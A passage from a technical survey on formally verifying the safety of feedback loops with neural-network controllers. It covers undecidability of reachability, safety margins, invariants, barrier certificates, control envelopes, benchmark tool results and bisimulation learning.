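If w is between 0 and 1/2, this factor is at most 1, so no state below 1 can move into U. The reachability computation then stops immediately, and if U is absorbing, the quotient has two classes.

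If w = 3/2, positive states double at every step. A state enters U within one step if x ≥ 1/2, within two if x ≥ 1/4, within three if x ≥ 1/8, and so on. Each round of Reach adds an interval half as long as the one before, so Reach never terminates. The states that eventually enter U are exactly the positive ones, but no Rᵢ contains them all. Every state x ≤ 0 is safe forever, as is clear from the formula, but running Reach never establishes this.

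The same thing happens for every weight w greater than 1/2, even though each region Rᵢ is just a single interval.

### What happens at the borderline

The cause is the state 0, which never enters U although states arbitrarily close to it do. More generally, suppose U includes its own boundary and one control step is a continuous function of the state, as it is for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh networks with continuous plants. Then Reach never stops if some state that never enters U is a limit of states that do.

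To prove this, let x be the safe state and choose any number n. The run from x stays at some positive distance from U for its first n steps. By continuity, every run that starts close enough to x also stays outside U for n steps. Some of these runs enter U later, so their entry times are greater than n. Since n was arbitrary, the entry times have no common bound.

For such a loop, Reach can therefore stop only if every borderline state enters U. The three-neuron controller from the earlier section meets this condition. The next state also varies continuously at its borderline state, 0.16, but that state moves to exactly 1, the edge of U, so it enters U.

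In control problems, the borderline is often a point of balance. Suppose a motor of limited strength holds up a hinged pole, and U means that the pole has fallen flat. The motor can lift the pole from a small tilt but not from a large one. At some tilt in between, the motor's full force exactly balances gravity. If the controller applies full force there, the pole can stay at that tilt forever. If the pole starts slightly beyond that tilt, it falls, and it takes longer to fall the closer it starts to the point of balance. Changing the network's weights slightly would generally move this point but not remove it. A controller that can recover from some states but not others will therefore often have an infinite quotient, even if it works well in practice.

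The rule does not cover controllers that switch abruptly between a few commands, such as ACAS Xu, because the next state can then differ sharply between neighbouring states. Control loops with such controllers can still have infinite quotients for other reasons.

### How much does a safety margin help?

A common reply, which Fränzle made for hybrid systems in 1999, is that undecidability affects only systems whose safety depends on a complete absence of noise. In 2001 Asarin and Bouajjani showed that reachability is decidable for several models, including piecewise-linear maps, when arbitrarily small disturbances do not change which states are reachable.

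The loop with one neuron illustrates the reply. Suppose w = 3/2 and a disturbance can shift the state by up to 0.1 in either direction at every step. We consider only the states x ≥ −1, a set that no run leaves. The worst disturbances take the loop from −1 through −0.4, −0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 to 1.1, so it enters U at the sixth step. Every other state can enter U in six steps or fewer, so Reach stops.

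Reach stops here because the answer has changed: the disturbance makes all the states x ≤ 0 unsafe, although they were safe without it. Any disturbance greater than zero has this effect, because negative states drift towards 0 and the slightest push past 0 sends them towards U. An engineer would not want to rely on safety that holds only without disturbances.

For loops that stay in a bounded set, a short proof shows that any safety margin is enough for a decision. We divide the set into finitely many cells at most δ wide, chosen so that X₀ is a union of cells. We draw an arrow from cell A to cell B if some state in A has its next state in B. As in any quotient, a path may enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, but the two states are at most δ apart, so a disturbance of size δ could take the loop from one to the other. Every path is therefore a possible run of the loop with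 disturbances of up to δ. If the loop remains safe under disturbances of some size ε, no path leads from X₀ to U once δ is at most ε, and a graph search proves that the loop is safe.

A program can therefore keep halving the width of the cells while another checks for violations after 0, 1, 2, … steps. One of them eventually stops unless the loop is safe but has no margin. The counter machines stored as powers of one half show how a loop can have no margin. To tell a counter value of 30 from 31, the network must distinguish two numbers that differ by less than a billionth, and larger values require even greater precision.

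A margin also avoids the need for Schanuel's conjecture. For a tanh network, a program can enclose the next states of each cell in a slightly larger box, which has the same effect as a slightly larger disturbance. Similarly, according to Ivanov and colleagues, the question about a sigmoid network becomes decidable if we may relax every constraint by a small rational number δ. Isac and colleagues report that, with an error tolerance, the corresponding question for a single evaluation is NP-complete. Only borderline cases, such as a run that touches the edge of U without crossing it, still require exact answers.

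The reply is therefore right about decidability, but it does not restore the finite quotient. Consider another loop with one neuron, in which the plant is x' = u and the network is

N(x) = −1 + ReLU(2x + 1).

States above −1/2 double at every step, and all the others move to −1 and stay there. The unsafe set is again {x ≥ 1}. If the loop starts between −1 and −1/2, it is safe even if every step adds a disturbance of up to 0.1, because the next state is at most −0.9. But Reach never terminates. Without disturbances, it generates the same intervals as before, starting at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With disturbances, the left endpoints approach −0.1 without reaching it, because the largest upward disturbance takes −0.1 back to itself, while every state above −0.1 can eventually enter U.

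The table shows the smallest state in Rᵢ after each round for the two loops.

| Round | First loop, no disturbance | First loop, disturbance up to 0.1 | Second loop, disturbance up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 5 | 0.031 | −0.45 | −0.066 |
| 6 | 0.016 | −1 (all states) | −0.083 |
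| Later rounds | Approaches 0 | Nothing new | Approaches −0.1 |

In the first loop, the disturbance removes the borderline, so Reach stops. In the second, the disturbance only moves the borderline from 0 to −0.1.

A finite quotient does not imply a margin either. If w = 1/2 in the first loop, positive states never move, so Reach stops at once and returns that every state below 1 is safe. But a disturbance of only 0.001 per step can push the state from 0.5 into the unsafe set in about 500 steps.

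While the program is still running, nobody can tell whether the margin is zero or just smaller than the current cells. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of state variables. The cruise-control benchmark has six, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells. Some variables, such as a counter in a controller's memory, are not subject to noise, so safety without a margin can be reliable for them.

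### Why rectangular automata do not cover these loops

All rectangular automata belong to STS3 and therefore to STS5, so a closed loop modelled as one would be guaranteed a finite quotient. A typical network loop violates the definition of a rectangular automaton in three ways.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyses one example, a collision-avoidance system whose networks select one of five turn rates once per second, from 3 degrees per second left to 3 right. The other aircraft's position relative to the controlled one changes at a rate that depends on the current heading, instead of a rate between constant bounds. The networks choose the turn rate from several variables jointly, not by comparing each one with constants. The relative position and heading also carry over unchanged when the turn rate changes, which violates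 the reset rule.

Dividing the state space into boxes and replacing the network and plant in each box with constant bounds on the rates solves the first two problems, since the bounds are constant and each edge of a box involves only one variable. But the bounds usually change from one box to the next, so the resulting model still violates the reset rule.

A harmless reset was possible for the thermostat because it has only one variable, and the temperature at each switch is known to within a degree. This no longer works with two variables. When a run crosses from one box to the next through the edge x₁ = 3, the value of x₁ is known exactly, so resetting it to 3 loses nothing. But x₂ can have any value along that edge. If its rate bounds change, the rule requires resetting it to a fixed interval. That interval has to span the whole edge to cover every real run, so the reset discards the information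 about where the run crossed.

Making the boxes smaller does not solve this. Suppose the boxes have width h and include their edges. Suppose also that x₁ rises at rate 1, while x₂ hardly moves but has slightly different rate bounds in each box. Crossings occur every h units of time, and at each one the reset can lift x₂ from the bottom of its box to the top, a distance of h. In the model, x₂ can therefore rise at an average rate of about 1, however small h is. A safety proof would have to allow for this motion, which does not exist in the real system.

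We could instead keep the boxes and leave out the resets. The model would be more faithful, but it would belong to the larger class of automata for which Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved reachability undecidable.

### Why jumps that forget the state matter

Another well-known result allows much richer continuous motion. In *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (2000), Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry proved that every o-minimal hybrid system has a finite bisimulation. A family of sets is o-minimal if every subset of the real line in it is a finite union of points and intervals. Sets defined with polynomials and exponentials have this property. They include the sets defined by sigmoid and tanh networks, but that alone doesn't mean the theorem covers systems controlled by such networks.

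But the theorem also requires that, after every jump between modes, the continuous state may be anywhere in a fixed set, regardless of where the jump began. The predecessors of any set under such a jump are then either all the states from which the jump is possible or none of them, so jumps never add new divisions within a mode. Only the continuous motion inside each mode can add them, and o-minimality ensures that it adds finitely many.

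A controller in a feedback loop does the opposite, because its purpose is to respond to the current state. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, a new command starts from exactly the position and heading that the previous command produced. Going backwards across a control step can therefore split a region in a new place every time. In the loop with one neuron and w = 3/2, all the sets Rᵢ are single intervals, so they satisfy the o-minimality condition, but there are infinitely many of them because each step starts from the current x and doubles it.

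Some machines do have jumps of the required kind. A robot arm that returns to a home position between jobs starts each job from the same small set of states, whatever happened before. If its motion during a job also met the theorem's conditions, a model whose only jumps were these returns would have a finite bisimulation. But a network that corrects the arm's motion many times during each job adds a jump at every correction, and none of these jumps resets the arm's position.

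## What can be proved when no finite quotient exists?

A finite bounded-reach quotient sorts all states by entry time, so it settles safety for every initial set at once. An engineer usually has only one initial set, and proving safety for it requires much less information.

In the loop with one neuron and w = 3/2, positive states double at every step and all others halve. Reach never stops on this loop, because each round adds a new interval of positive states. But safety is easy to prove if X₀ contains no positive states. Half of a number that is at most zero is also at most zero, so no run ever becomes positive, and therefore none reaches 1. The quotient is infinite because of the entry times of the positive states, which this proof does not use.

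### Inductive invariants

The proof works because {x ≤ 0} is an inductive invariant. In general, a set I is an inductive invariant if

- X₀ lies in I,
- I does not overlap U, and
- every next state of every state in I is also in I.

If I is a region, a program can check all three conditions. The third holds exactly when I does not overlap Pre(complement of I), so checking it takes one application of Pre, one intersection and one emptiness test. None of these steps has to be repeated, and the conclusion covers runs of any length.

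An invariant divides the states into two classes, I and everything else. The only transition from I is to itself, so a graph search that starts in I never marks the other class. The other class can group states that none of the five equivalences would merge. In the example, it contains both 5, which is already unsafe, and 0.001, which takes ten steps to enter U.

More generally, a safety proof needs only a *one-sided abstraction*, a finite graph in which every run of the loop traces a path. Similarity requires two states to simulate each other, but here the graph only has to simulate the loop. If no path leads from X₀ to an unsafe class, the loop is safe. If there is such a path, it may be a false alarm, so a one-sided abstraction cannot prove the loop unsafe, whereas a finite bounded-reach quotient can.

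Every safe loop has an inductive invariant. The largest one is the set of all states from which U cannot be reached, which is invariant because every successor of such a state is also in the set. The smallest is the set of states reachable from X₀, and all others lie between the two.

The difficulty is therefore in describing and finding an invariant. A program can check any candidate that is a finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients, so the undecidability result in the previous section implies that some safe ReLU loops have no invariant of this form.

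### Propagating sets forward

One approach is to approximate the smallest invariant from X₀ outwards. A program starts with a set S₀ that contains X₀ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute a set that contains every command the network can give in Sₖ.
2. Compute a set Sₖ₊₁ that contains every state the plant can reach from Sₖ in one control period under those commands.
3. Check that Sₖ₊₁ does not overlap U.

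If S₀ does not overlap U and the check succeeds T times, the loop is safe for T steps. To cover all later steps, the program can compare each new set with the earlier ones. If Sₖ₊₁ lies inside the union of S₀, …, Sₖ, that union is an inductive invariant, because every step from one of these sets leads into the next, and Sₖ₊₁ is already inside the union.

This can succeed where Reach runs forever. In the second loop of the previous section, the network maps every state at or below −0.5 to −1 and doubles all others. Suppose the loop starts in [−1, −0.5] with a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step. Then S₁ and S₂ are both [−1.1, −0.9], so the computation stops after two steps with the invariant [−1.1, −0.5].

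Exact forward propagation can also run forever. If the first loop (w = 3/2) starts in [−1, −0.5], the next sets are [−0.5, −0.25], [−0.25, −0.125] and so on, and none lies inside the earlier ones. The program can complete the proof by replacing the growing union with the overestimate [−1, 0], since all next states then lie in [−0.5, 0]. This is called *widening*. But even a slight overshoot makes the proof fail, because [−1, 0.001] contains states that double until they enter U.

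### Where the error grows

In practice the sets are almost always too large, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the plant is x' = x + u and the network computes u = −x/2, which takes two ReLU neurons. The true next state is x/2, so all runs shrink towards zero. A program that stores only intervals starts with states in [−1, 1], finds commands in [−0.5, 0.5], and adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5], because it does not record that positive states receive negative commands. After ten steps its interval extends from about −58 to 58, although every real state is within 0.001 of zero.

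The shape of the sets can also cause errors. Suppose a plant with two variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step, and the program encloses each result in an upright square. The area of the square doubles every time. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the enclosure has 256 times the area of the original set.

The tools in the ARCH-COMP competition limit these errors by recording how quantities depend on each other. As Sasaki and colleagues describe, CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between linear functions of the state. It combines these bounds with *Taylor models* of the plant, which are polynomials with an error interval. In the example with u = −x/2, linear bounds would be exact. In larger networks, every neuron that could be either on or off within the current set adds some error. If the result is still too coarse, the tools split the initial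 set and propagate each piece separately.

### What current tools can prove

The table summarises the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report for three of the four tools. Each controller counts as a separate problem, as does each starting condition of the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS. The tools did not all attempt the same problems, so the counts can't be used to rank them.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
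|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, which can change the result. It found that a single-pendulum controller violates its requirement, while the other three tools proved the same controller correct when it acts every 0.05 seconds.

To refute a requirement, CORA and JuliaReach start from an initial state whose run appears to violate it, then enclose that run in small sets so that rounding errors cannot produce a false violation. An undecided result means only that the sets grew too large. For one double-pendulum controller, CORA could not reach a verdict, but CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 67 seconds after splitting the initial set into 225 pieces. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded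 only on an initial set a hundredth as wide in each of six directions, which has 10¹² times less volume.

The number of steps matters as well as the size of the initial set. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, and its requirement extends to 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement only for an initial set with 40% of the original width in each direction, and CROWN-Reach left it undecided. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although JuliaReach verified it for half the range of initial speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear safety condition, which limits speed according to distance from the target.

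The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

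The results have hardly changed since 2025, apart from some faster running times, and the networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons. All the proofs cover behavior only up to the benchmark's time limit. To extend them past that limit, a tool would have to find a reachable set that lies inside the earlier ones, which requires the loop to contract faster than the errors grow.

Some models would have to change first. In the cruise-control benchmark, both cars' positions keep increasing during the test, so no later set can lie inside an earlier one unless the program tracks the distance between the cars instead. The car ahead also never stops braking, so in the model it would start driving backwards after about 16 seconds.

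### Barrier certificates

Instead of computing an invariant step by step, a program can guess one and check it. A convenient way to write down the guess is a function B that assigns a number to each state, with I = {x : B(x) ≤ 0}. The three conditions for an invariant then become

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 for every x in U, and
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every next state x' of x.

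A function that meets these conditions is a *barrier certificate*. For the loop with one neuron, B(x) = x is enough.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) points out that a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. If the system is safe, the certificate B can be 0 on the largest invariant and 1 everywhere else. That function is rarely useful, because writing it down requires knowing which states are safe.

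For a plant that moves continuously according to ẋ = f(x), it is enough to check the edge of I, since a run cannot leave I without crossing it. In their version of the third condition, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, require

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 whenever B(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which B changes along a run, so B must be falling wherever it is zero. In a discrete model of a sampled loop, the state can jump across the edge from deep inside I, so the third condition has to be checked throughout I.

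### Looking several steps ahead

A simple function may narrowly fail as a certificate. Consider the three-neuron controller from an earlier section, whose output is never below 0.7, with unsafe set {x ≥ 1} and initial states in [0.3, 0.5]. The candidate invariant {x ≤ 0.7} contains every initial state and no unsafe state, but it is not an invariant because it contains 0.2, which moves to 1.2.

No run can reach 0.2 after the first step, since every later state is at least 0.7. The method of *k-induction* uses such facts by looking at K consecutive states instead of one. Alavi and colleagues state the conditions with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η:

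- B ≤ γ at the first K states of every run from X₀,
- B ≥ η at every state in U, and
- if B ≤ δ at K consecutive states of any run, then B ≤ δ at the next state.

The function B(x) = x works for the three-neuron loop when K = 2, γ = δ = 0.7 and η = 1. Runs from [0.3, 0.5] move to 0.7, so the first condition holds. If two consecutive states are at most 0.7, the second must be exactly 0.7, and the next state is also 0.7. No choice of thresholds works for this function when K = 1.

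Every safe loop already has an ordinary certificate, so looking further ahead does not make more loops provable. For the three-neuron loop, an ordinary certificate could describe the interval [0.3, 0.7]. Looking further ahead may allow a simpler function to serve as the certificate.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version of k-induction, in which B may increase by at most ε per step and must be no higher after k steps than before them. If a run starts with B ≤ 0, B therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε during the run, so it only has to be greater than this bound throughout U.

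One test of the method used a system with two variables and exponential and trigonometric terms, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The certificate B was a network with four hidden neurons. A solver found a state where the first candidate violated the conditions. Retraining with 20 nearby points added to the data produced a second candidate, which passed. This candidate failed the ordinary test with k = 1, in which B may not rise at all.

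Wooding and colleagues also reconstructed the equations of motion from a single short run and a list of terms that might appear in them, instead of giving the solver the equations. The result is a proof about the real system only if the data contain no noise and the list includes every term that matters.

### Finding and checking a certificate

The experiment follows a common pattern: one program trains a candidate and another searches for counterexamples. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two. During training, their program computes bounds on B over the whole initial set and the whole unsafe set. It also divides the state space into pieces, discards those where B cannot be zero, and bounds B's rate of change on the rest. The training error adds up all violations these bounds allow. If it reaches zero, no violation exists, and the network is a proven certificate.

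They tested 13 systems with two to nine variables, training from ten random initial networks for each, and every attempt succeeded. A linear system with eight variables took one second on average, compared with 48 seconds for FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and checking. FOSSIL was faster on some small systems, including one with an exponential term, which it solved in 0.1 seconds instead of 19.

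Whether training produced a certificate depended on the certificate network's architecture. For the system with the exponential term, a network with one linear layer never produced a certificate within 10,000 rounds of training, while one with three linear layers and suitable settings succeeded in nine of ten attempts. The system was safe in every case, so a failed search does not show that a system is unsafe.

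None of these 13 systems contains a learned controller, as the only neural network is the certificate. To apply the method to a control loop with a neural-network controller, the program would have to enclose the controller's output as well, which would add to the error. If the controller acts only at fixed intervals, the check at the edge of I would also have to change.

Alavi and colleagues train a controller together with its certificate for *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. The certificate can be monotone as well if the unsafe set is upward-closed, meaning that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. For example, adding cars to an overcrowded road network leaves it overcrowded.

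Monotonicity reduces the check on a whole box of states to two corners. Let a be the lowest corner of the box and b the highest, and let f give the next state. For K = 1 and no disturbances, the program checks that

if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(f(b)) ≤ δ.

If a state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(a) ≤ δ, because a is no higher than x. The check then gives B(f(b)) ≤ δ, and f(x) is no higher than f(b), so B(f(x)) ≤ δ.

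The method can therefore handle systems far too large for a grid. For a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, Alavi and colleagues obtained a certified controller in under seven minutes, using 9,007 simulated states. They also certified a power-grid model with 13,659 variables. For a road network with 1,000 variables, they looked K = 50,000 steps ahead.

But many feedback loops are not monotone. The three-neuron controller is not monotone because its output rises and then falls. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a proof for the larger system may be harder to find. If their search uses up its budget, it returns failure, which again does not mean the system is unsafe.

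Checking a given certificate is easier than finding one, and for ReLU certificates the check can be exact. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a ReLU certificate B is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra, so its gradient w is constant on each one. For a continuous system, no run leaves I if and only if, on every polyhedron that contains a stretch of the boundary of I, w · f(x) ≤ 0 at every point of that stretch.

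Their program finds one of these polyhedra by repeatedly halving a line between an initial and an unsafe state, then follows the edge from one polyhedron to the next. It proved some of the 24 certificates in the experiments and refuted the rest. Run times ranged from four seconds to almost nine hours. The longest was for a system with six variables and a certificate with two layers of only 12 neurons.

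A system can be safe even if a proposed certificate is refuted. In the one-neuron loop, B(x) = x − 0.5 fails because 0.4 moves to 0.8, but B(x) = x proves that the loop is safe from every initial state x ≤ 0. If Reach stops and shows that an initial state can enter U, however, no other method could prove the loop safe.

### Control envelopes

So far the controller has been part of the system under study. One can instead prove first which commands are safe, and then check that the network always chooses one of them. A *control envelope* assigns a set E(x) of permitted commands to each state x. Suppose there is a set I that contains X₀, does not overlap U, and satisfies

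if x is in I and u is in E(x), then P(x, u) is in I.

Any controller that always chooses a command from E(x) then keeps the plant safe forever. To prove that a network N does so, a verifier must show that N(x) is in E(x) for every x in I. This check involves only one evaluation of the network, so no errors accumulate from step to step.

In the loop with one neuron, the plant is x' = x/2 + u. If I = {x ≤ 0}, the permitted commands satisfy u ≤ −x/2. For x ≤ 0, the network's output w · ReLU(x) is zero, which is permitted. A single check therefore proves safety for every weight w, including those for which Reach never stops.

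Some barrier certificates already provide an envelope. A *control barrier function* guarantees that every state in I has at least one suitable command. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, a common condition is that some permitted u satisfies

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x),

where α is a positive constant. Since B is negative inside I, it may rise there, but less and less quickly as the state approaches the edge.

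In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check this condition for smooth networks, such as those with tanh activations. They divide the state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and compute linear bounds on every term in the condition. On each simplex, the bounds prove the condition, refute it, or are too loose to decide. If they are too loose, the simplex is split in two. For one function with two layers of 64 neurons, verification took 1.7 seconds, while the solver dReal took more than ten minutes. The hardest benchmark required about three million simplices and 36 minutes.

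Such a proof shows that a safe command exists, but not that a trained controller chooses it. To show that, the inequality must hold with u = N(x). If the inequality sometimes fails, an engineer can still use the function as a *safety filter*, which replaces unsuitable commands while the machine runs.

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, starts from an envelope that engineers have already proved safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. According to Sirman and colleagues, it derives a specification for the network from this envelope, and any network that meets it inherits the envelope's proof of safety for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance. They also built NCubeV, a tool that breaks such specifications down into linear problems, because the specifications often contain products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot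 handle.

*Vancomycert*, the antibiotic case study from the first section, follows the same plan, but Sirman and colleagues had to construct their own envelope, which permits any dose whose peak contribution keeps the concentration within the safe limit.

The formula for the peak contains exponentials, whose values are generally irrational. Sirman and colleagues therefore give the network verifier, Marabou, rational upper and lower bounds and use the proof assistant Rocq to confirm that the bounds are correct. Marabou also cannot distinguish "less than" from "at most". To avoid an error at the limit, they require the network to give practically no drug when the concentration is within 1% of the limit.

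The final proof depends on the software that connects these steps. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The proof also covers only overdoses. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy the condition, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.

A network that outputs a command outside the envelope may still be safe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the state where this happens may never occur. In the plant x' = x/2 + u, a controller might let the state overshoot from −0.1 to 0.05 and then bring it back below zero. This violates the envelope for {x ≤ 0}, although the state never comes close to 1. After finding a violation, the engineer can look for a larger set I, retrain the network, or add a safety filter.

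### Predicate abstraction

The last method uses finite graphs again, but the user chooses how to merge the states. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as x ≥ 1. *Predicate abstraction* merges all states in which the same predicates are true, so m predicates give at most 2ᵐ classes. A solver checks the possible transitions between these classes one at a time, and each check involves only one control step.

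If graph search finds a path from X₀ to an unsafe class, the program checks whether the loop has a real run x₀, x₁, … that visits the same classes in the same order. If it does, the loop is unsafe. Otherwise the program adds a predicate that removes the false path and starts again. This procedure is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies predicate abstraction to neural networks that choose from a finite list of actions. Its graph contains a transition from a class under an action only if the network chooses that action in some state of the class. Without this restriction, the graph would also contain behavior that the network has learned to avoid. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann later added automatic refinement. A path in the graph can be false because the network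 chooses the required action in one state of a class but not in the state that the run reaches, so refinement sometimes has to add predicates that separate states by the network's choices.

Whether refinement ends depends on which predicates the program adds. Suppose the loop with w = 3/2 starts in [−1, −0.5], and the only predicate is x ≥ 1. The class x < 1 then has a transition to U, because 0.6 moves to 1.2, and the search raises a false alarm. If the program responds by adding the predecessors of U, it adds the predicate x ≥ 1/2. Further false alarms lead it to add x ≥ 1/4, x ≥ 1/8, and so on, repeating the endless computation of Reach. If it adds x > 0 instead, the class x ≤ 0 has a transition only to itself, and the proof is complete.

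Adding predecessors guarantees that the procedure ends with a correct verdict if the bounded-reach quotient is finite, because there are then only finitely many predecessor predicates to add. When the quotient is infinite, a program has to guess predicates such as x > 0 from other information, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching.

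## Can a looser bisimulation succeed where bounded reachability fails?

Bisimilarity is stricter than bounded-reach equivalence only when it compares runs step by step. In that case, a loop with infinitely many bounded-reach classes also has infinitely many bisimilarity classes. In the one-neuron loop with w = 3/2, all states between 0 and 1 double until they enter U, and bounded-reach equivalence separates them only because some take longer to get there. An equivalence that compares the order of events but not their timing can merge them all.

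### Ignoring how long a run stays

A run *stutters* when it takes a step without leaving its class. A *stutter-insensitive bisimulation* merges states whose runs pass through the same classes in the same order, however long they stutter in each. For a loop without disturbances, Abate and colleagues, in *Bisimulation Learning*, require two things:

- All states in a class have the same observables.
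- If some state in a class R moves to another class Q, then every state in R eventually moves to Q and stays in R until it does.

States in the same class can take different times to leave it, but either all of them leave eventually or none does.

The one-neuron loop has three classes under this definition. Runs that start at x ≤ 0 stay there forever, runs that start between 0 and 1 eventually enter U, and runs in U stay in U. The quotient has a transition from the middle class to U. It has none from the middle class to itself, even though 0.1 moves to 0.2, because a transition from a class to itself in this kind of quotient means that a run can stay there forever, and no run stays between 0 and 1 forever.

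The quotient preserves every LTL formula that does not use the word "next". "Never enters U" is such a formula, and so is "returns to G infinitely often", which bounded-reach equivalence does not preserve. On the other hand, the quotient no longer shows how soon a run becomes unsafe. Neither equivalence is therefore coarser than the other, as three loops from earlier sections illustrate:

| Loop | Bisimilarity | Bounded-reach | Stutter-insensitive |
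|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, w = 3/2 | Infinite | Infinite | 3 classes |
| Turning wheel | Infinite | 4 classes | 2 classes |
| Robot that uses up spare parts | Infinite | 3 classes | Infinite |

Every run on the wheel alternates forever between U and the other half of the circle, so only the current half matters. The robot with k parts docks exactly k more times. Even if we ignore the time between visits, the number of visits still differs for each k, so each k needs its own classes.

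If U is absorbing and there are no disturbances, every loop, including those whose ReLU networks run counter machines, has at most three classes: the unsafe states, the states that will become unsafe, and the states that never will. Reach equivalence gives the same three classes when U is absorbing. In both cases, no algorithm can find the classes for every ReLU loop. A finite quotient always exists, but someone has to guess its classes and prove the guess correct.

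### Proving a guess with ranking functions

The second condition above refers to runs of any length, so a solver cannot check it directly. Abate and colleagues replace it with a condition on single steps. Let f(x) be the next state of x. For every class R that runs leave for another class Q, they look for a function h that assigns a whole number 0, 1, 2, … to each state, such that every x in R satisfies

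f(x) ∈ Q, or f(x) ∈ R and h(f(x)) < h(x).

A whole number cannot decrease forever, so every run leaves R, and the condition allows it to go only to Q. Such an h is a *ranking function*, which computer scientists also use to prove that programs terminate. A class that no run leaves doesn't need one. If h is constant, every state in R must move to Q immediately, which gives ordinary bisimulation as a special case.

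*Bisimulation learning* searches for the classes and the ranking functions together. It describes the classes by a decision tree. The top of the tree tests the observables, and each lower branching point tests a linear inequality whose coefficients are still unknown. Each leaf is a class with its own next class and its own linear ranking function. The search then repeats these steps:

1. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions on a finite set of sampled states.
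2. A solver searches the whole state space for a state that violates the conditions with these coefficients.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and returns to step 1. If there is none, the classes form a valid bisimulation.

If no coefficients fit the samples, the program adds a layer to the tree, which doubles the number of available classes. The initial samples can be few and arbitrary, because the proof depends only on the search in step 2.

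Abate and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two whole numbers from the larger until they are equal. On positive inputs this is Euclid's algorithm, which terminates, but on unequal inputs that are not both positive it runs forever. The learned quotient has the same form as the one-neuron loop's, with one class for finished runs, one for runs that will finish and one for runs that never will.

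### Several possible next states

*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems whose states have several possible next states. The name comes from *branching bisimulation*, the corresponding equivalence for systems that label actions instead of states. Every run from one state must now have a matching run from the other. Two runs match if they can be cut into finite pieces that lie in the same classes in the same order. The quotient then preserves all of CTL* except "next", including requirements like "the goal can still be reached from every state the loop gets into".

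The ranking function r now depends on two states. If s and t are in the same class and s can move to s′, at least one of the following must hold:

- t can move to the class of s′.
- s′ is in the class of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s).
- t can move to a state t′ in its own class, and r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t).

The last option lets t take extra steps before it matches the move, and the falling rank keeps the number of extra steps finite.

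The method assumes that each state has at most k next states, for some fixed k. This turns "t can move to" into a formula that a solver handles well, because it can check the k possibilities one by one. VerticalCAS satisfies the assumption because its pilot responds to advice with one of three accelerations. The ARCH-COMP car model is outside the method's scope because its unknown acceleration error can take any value in an interval.

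The table summarises the 2025 paper's run times, which were limited to 500 seconds per problem. nuXmv, Ultimate, CPAChecker and T2 are established verification tools.

| Problems | Branching bisimulation learning | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation, 250 to 250 million states | 0.7–5.3 s | nuXmv: under 0.1 s on the smallest; on the largest, 57–161 s for safety and no answer for repeated synchronisation |
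| Termination of 12 programs | 0.2–1.8 s | Ultimate: 0.1–3.5 s; CPAChecker: 0.2–25 s; nuXmv timed out on 6 |
| Branching-time requirements for 22 programs | 0.1–1.3 s, with one time-out | T2 timed out on at least one requirement for 12 of them |
| Two robots avoiding a collision, 3 versions | 0.5–1.0 s | nuXmv: 0.02–0.03 s; Ultimate: 0.1–28 s |

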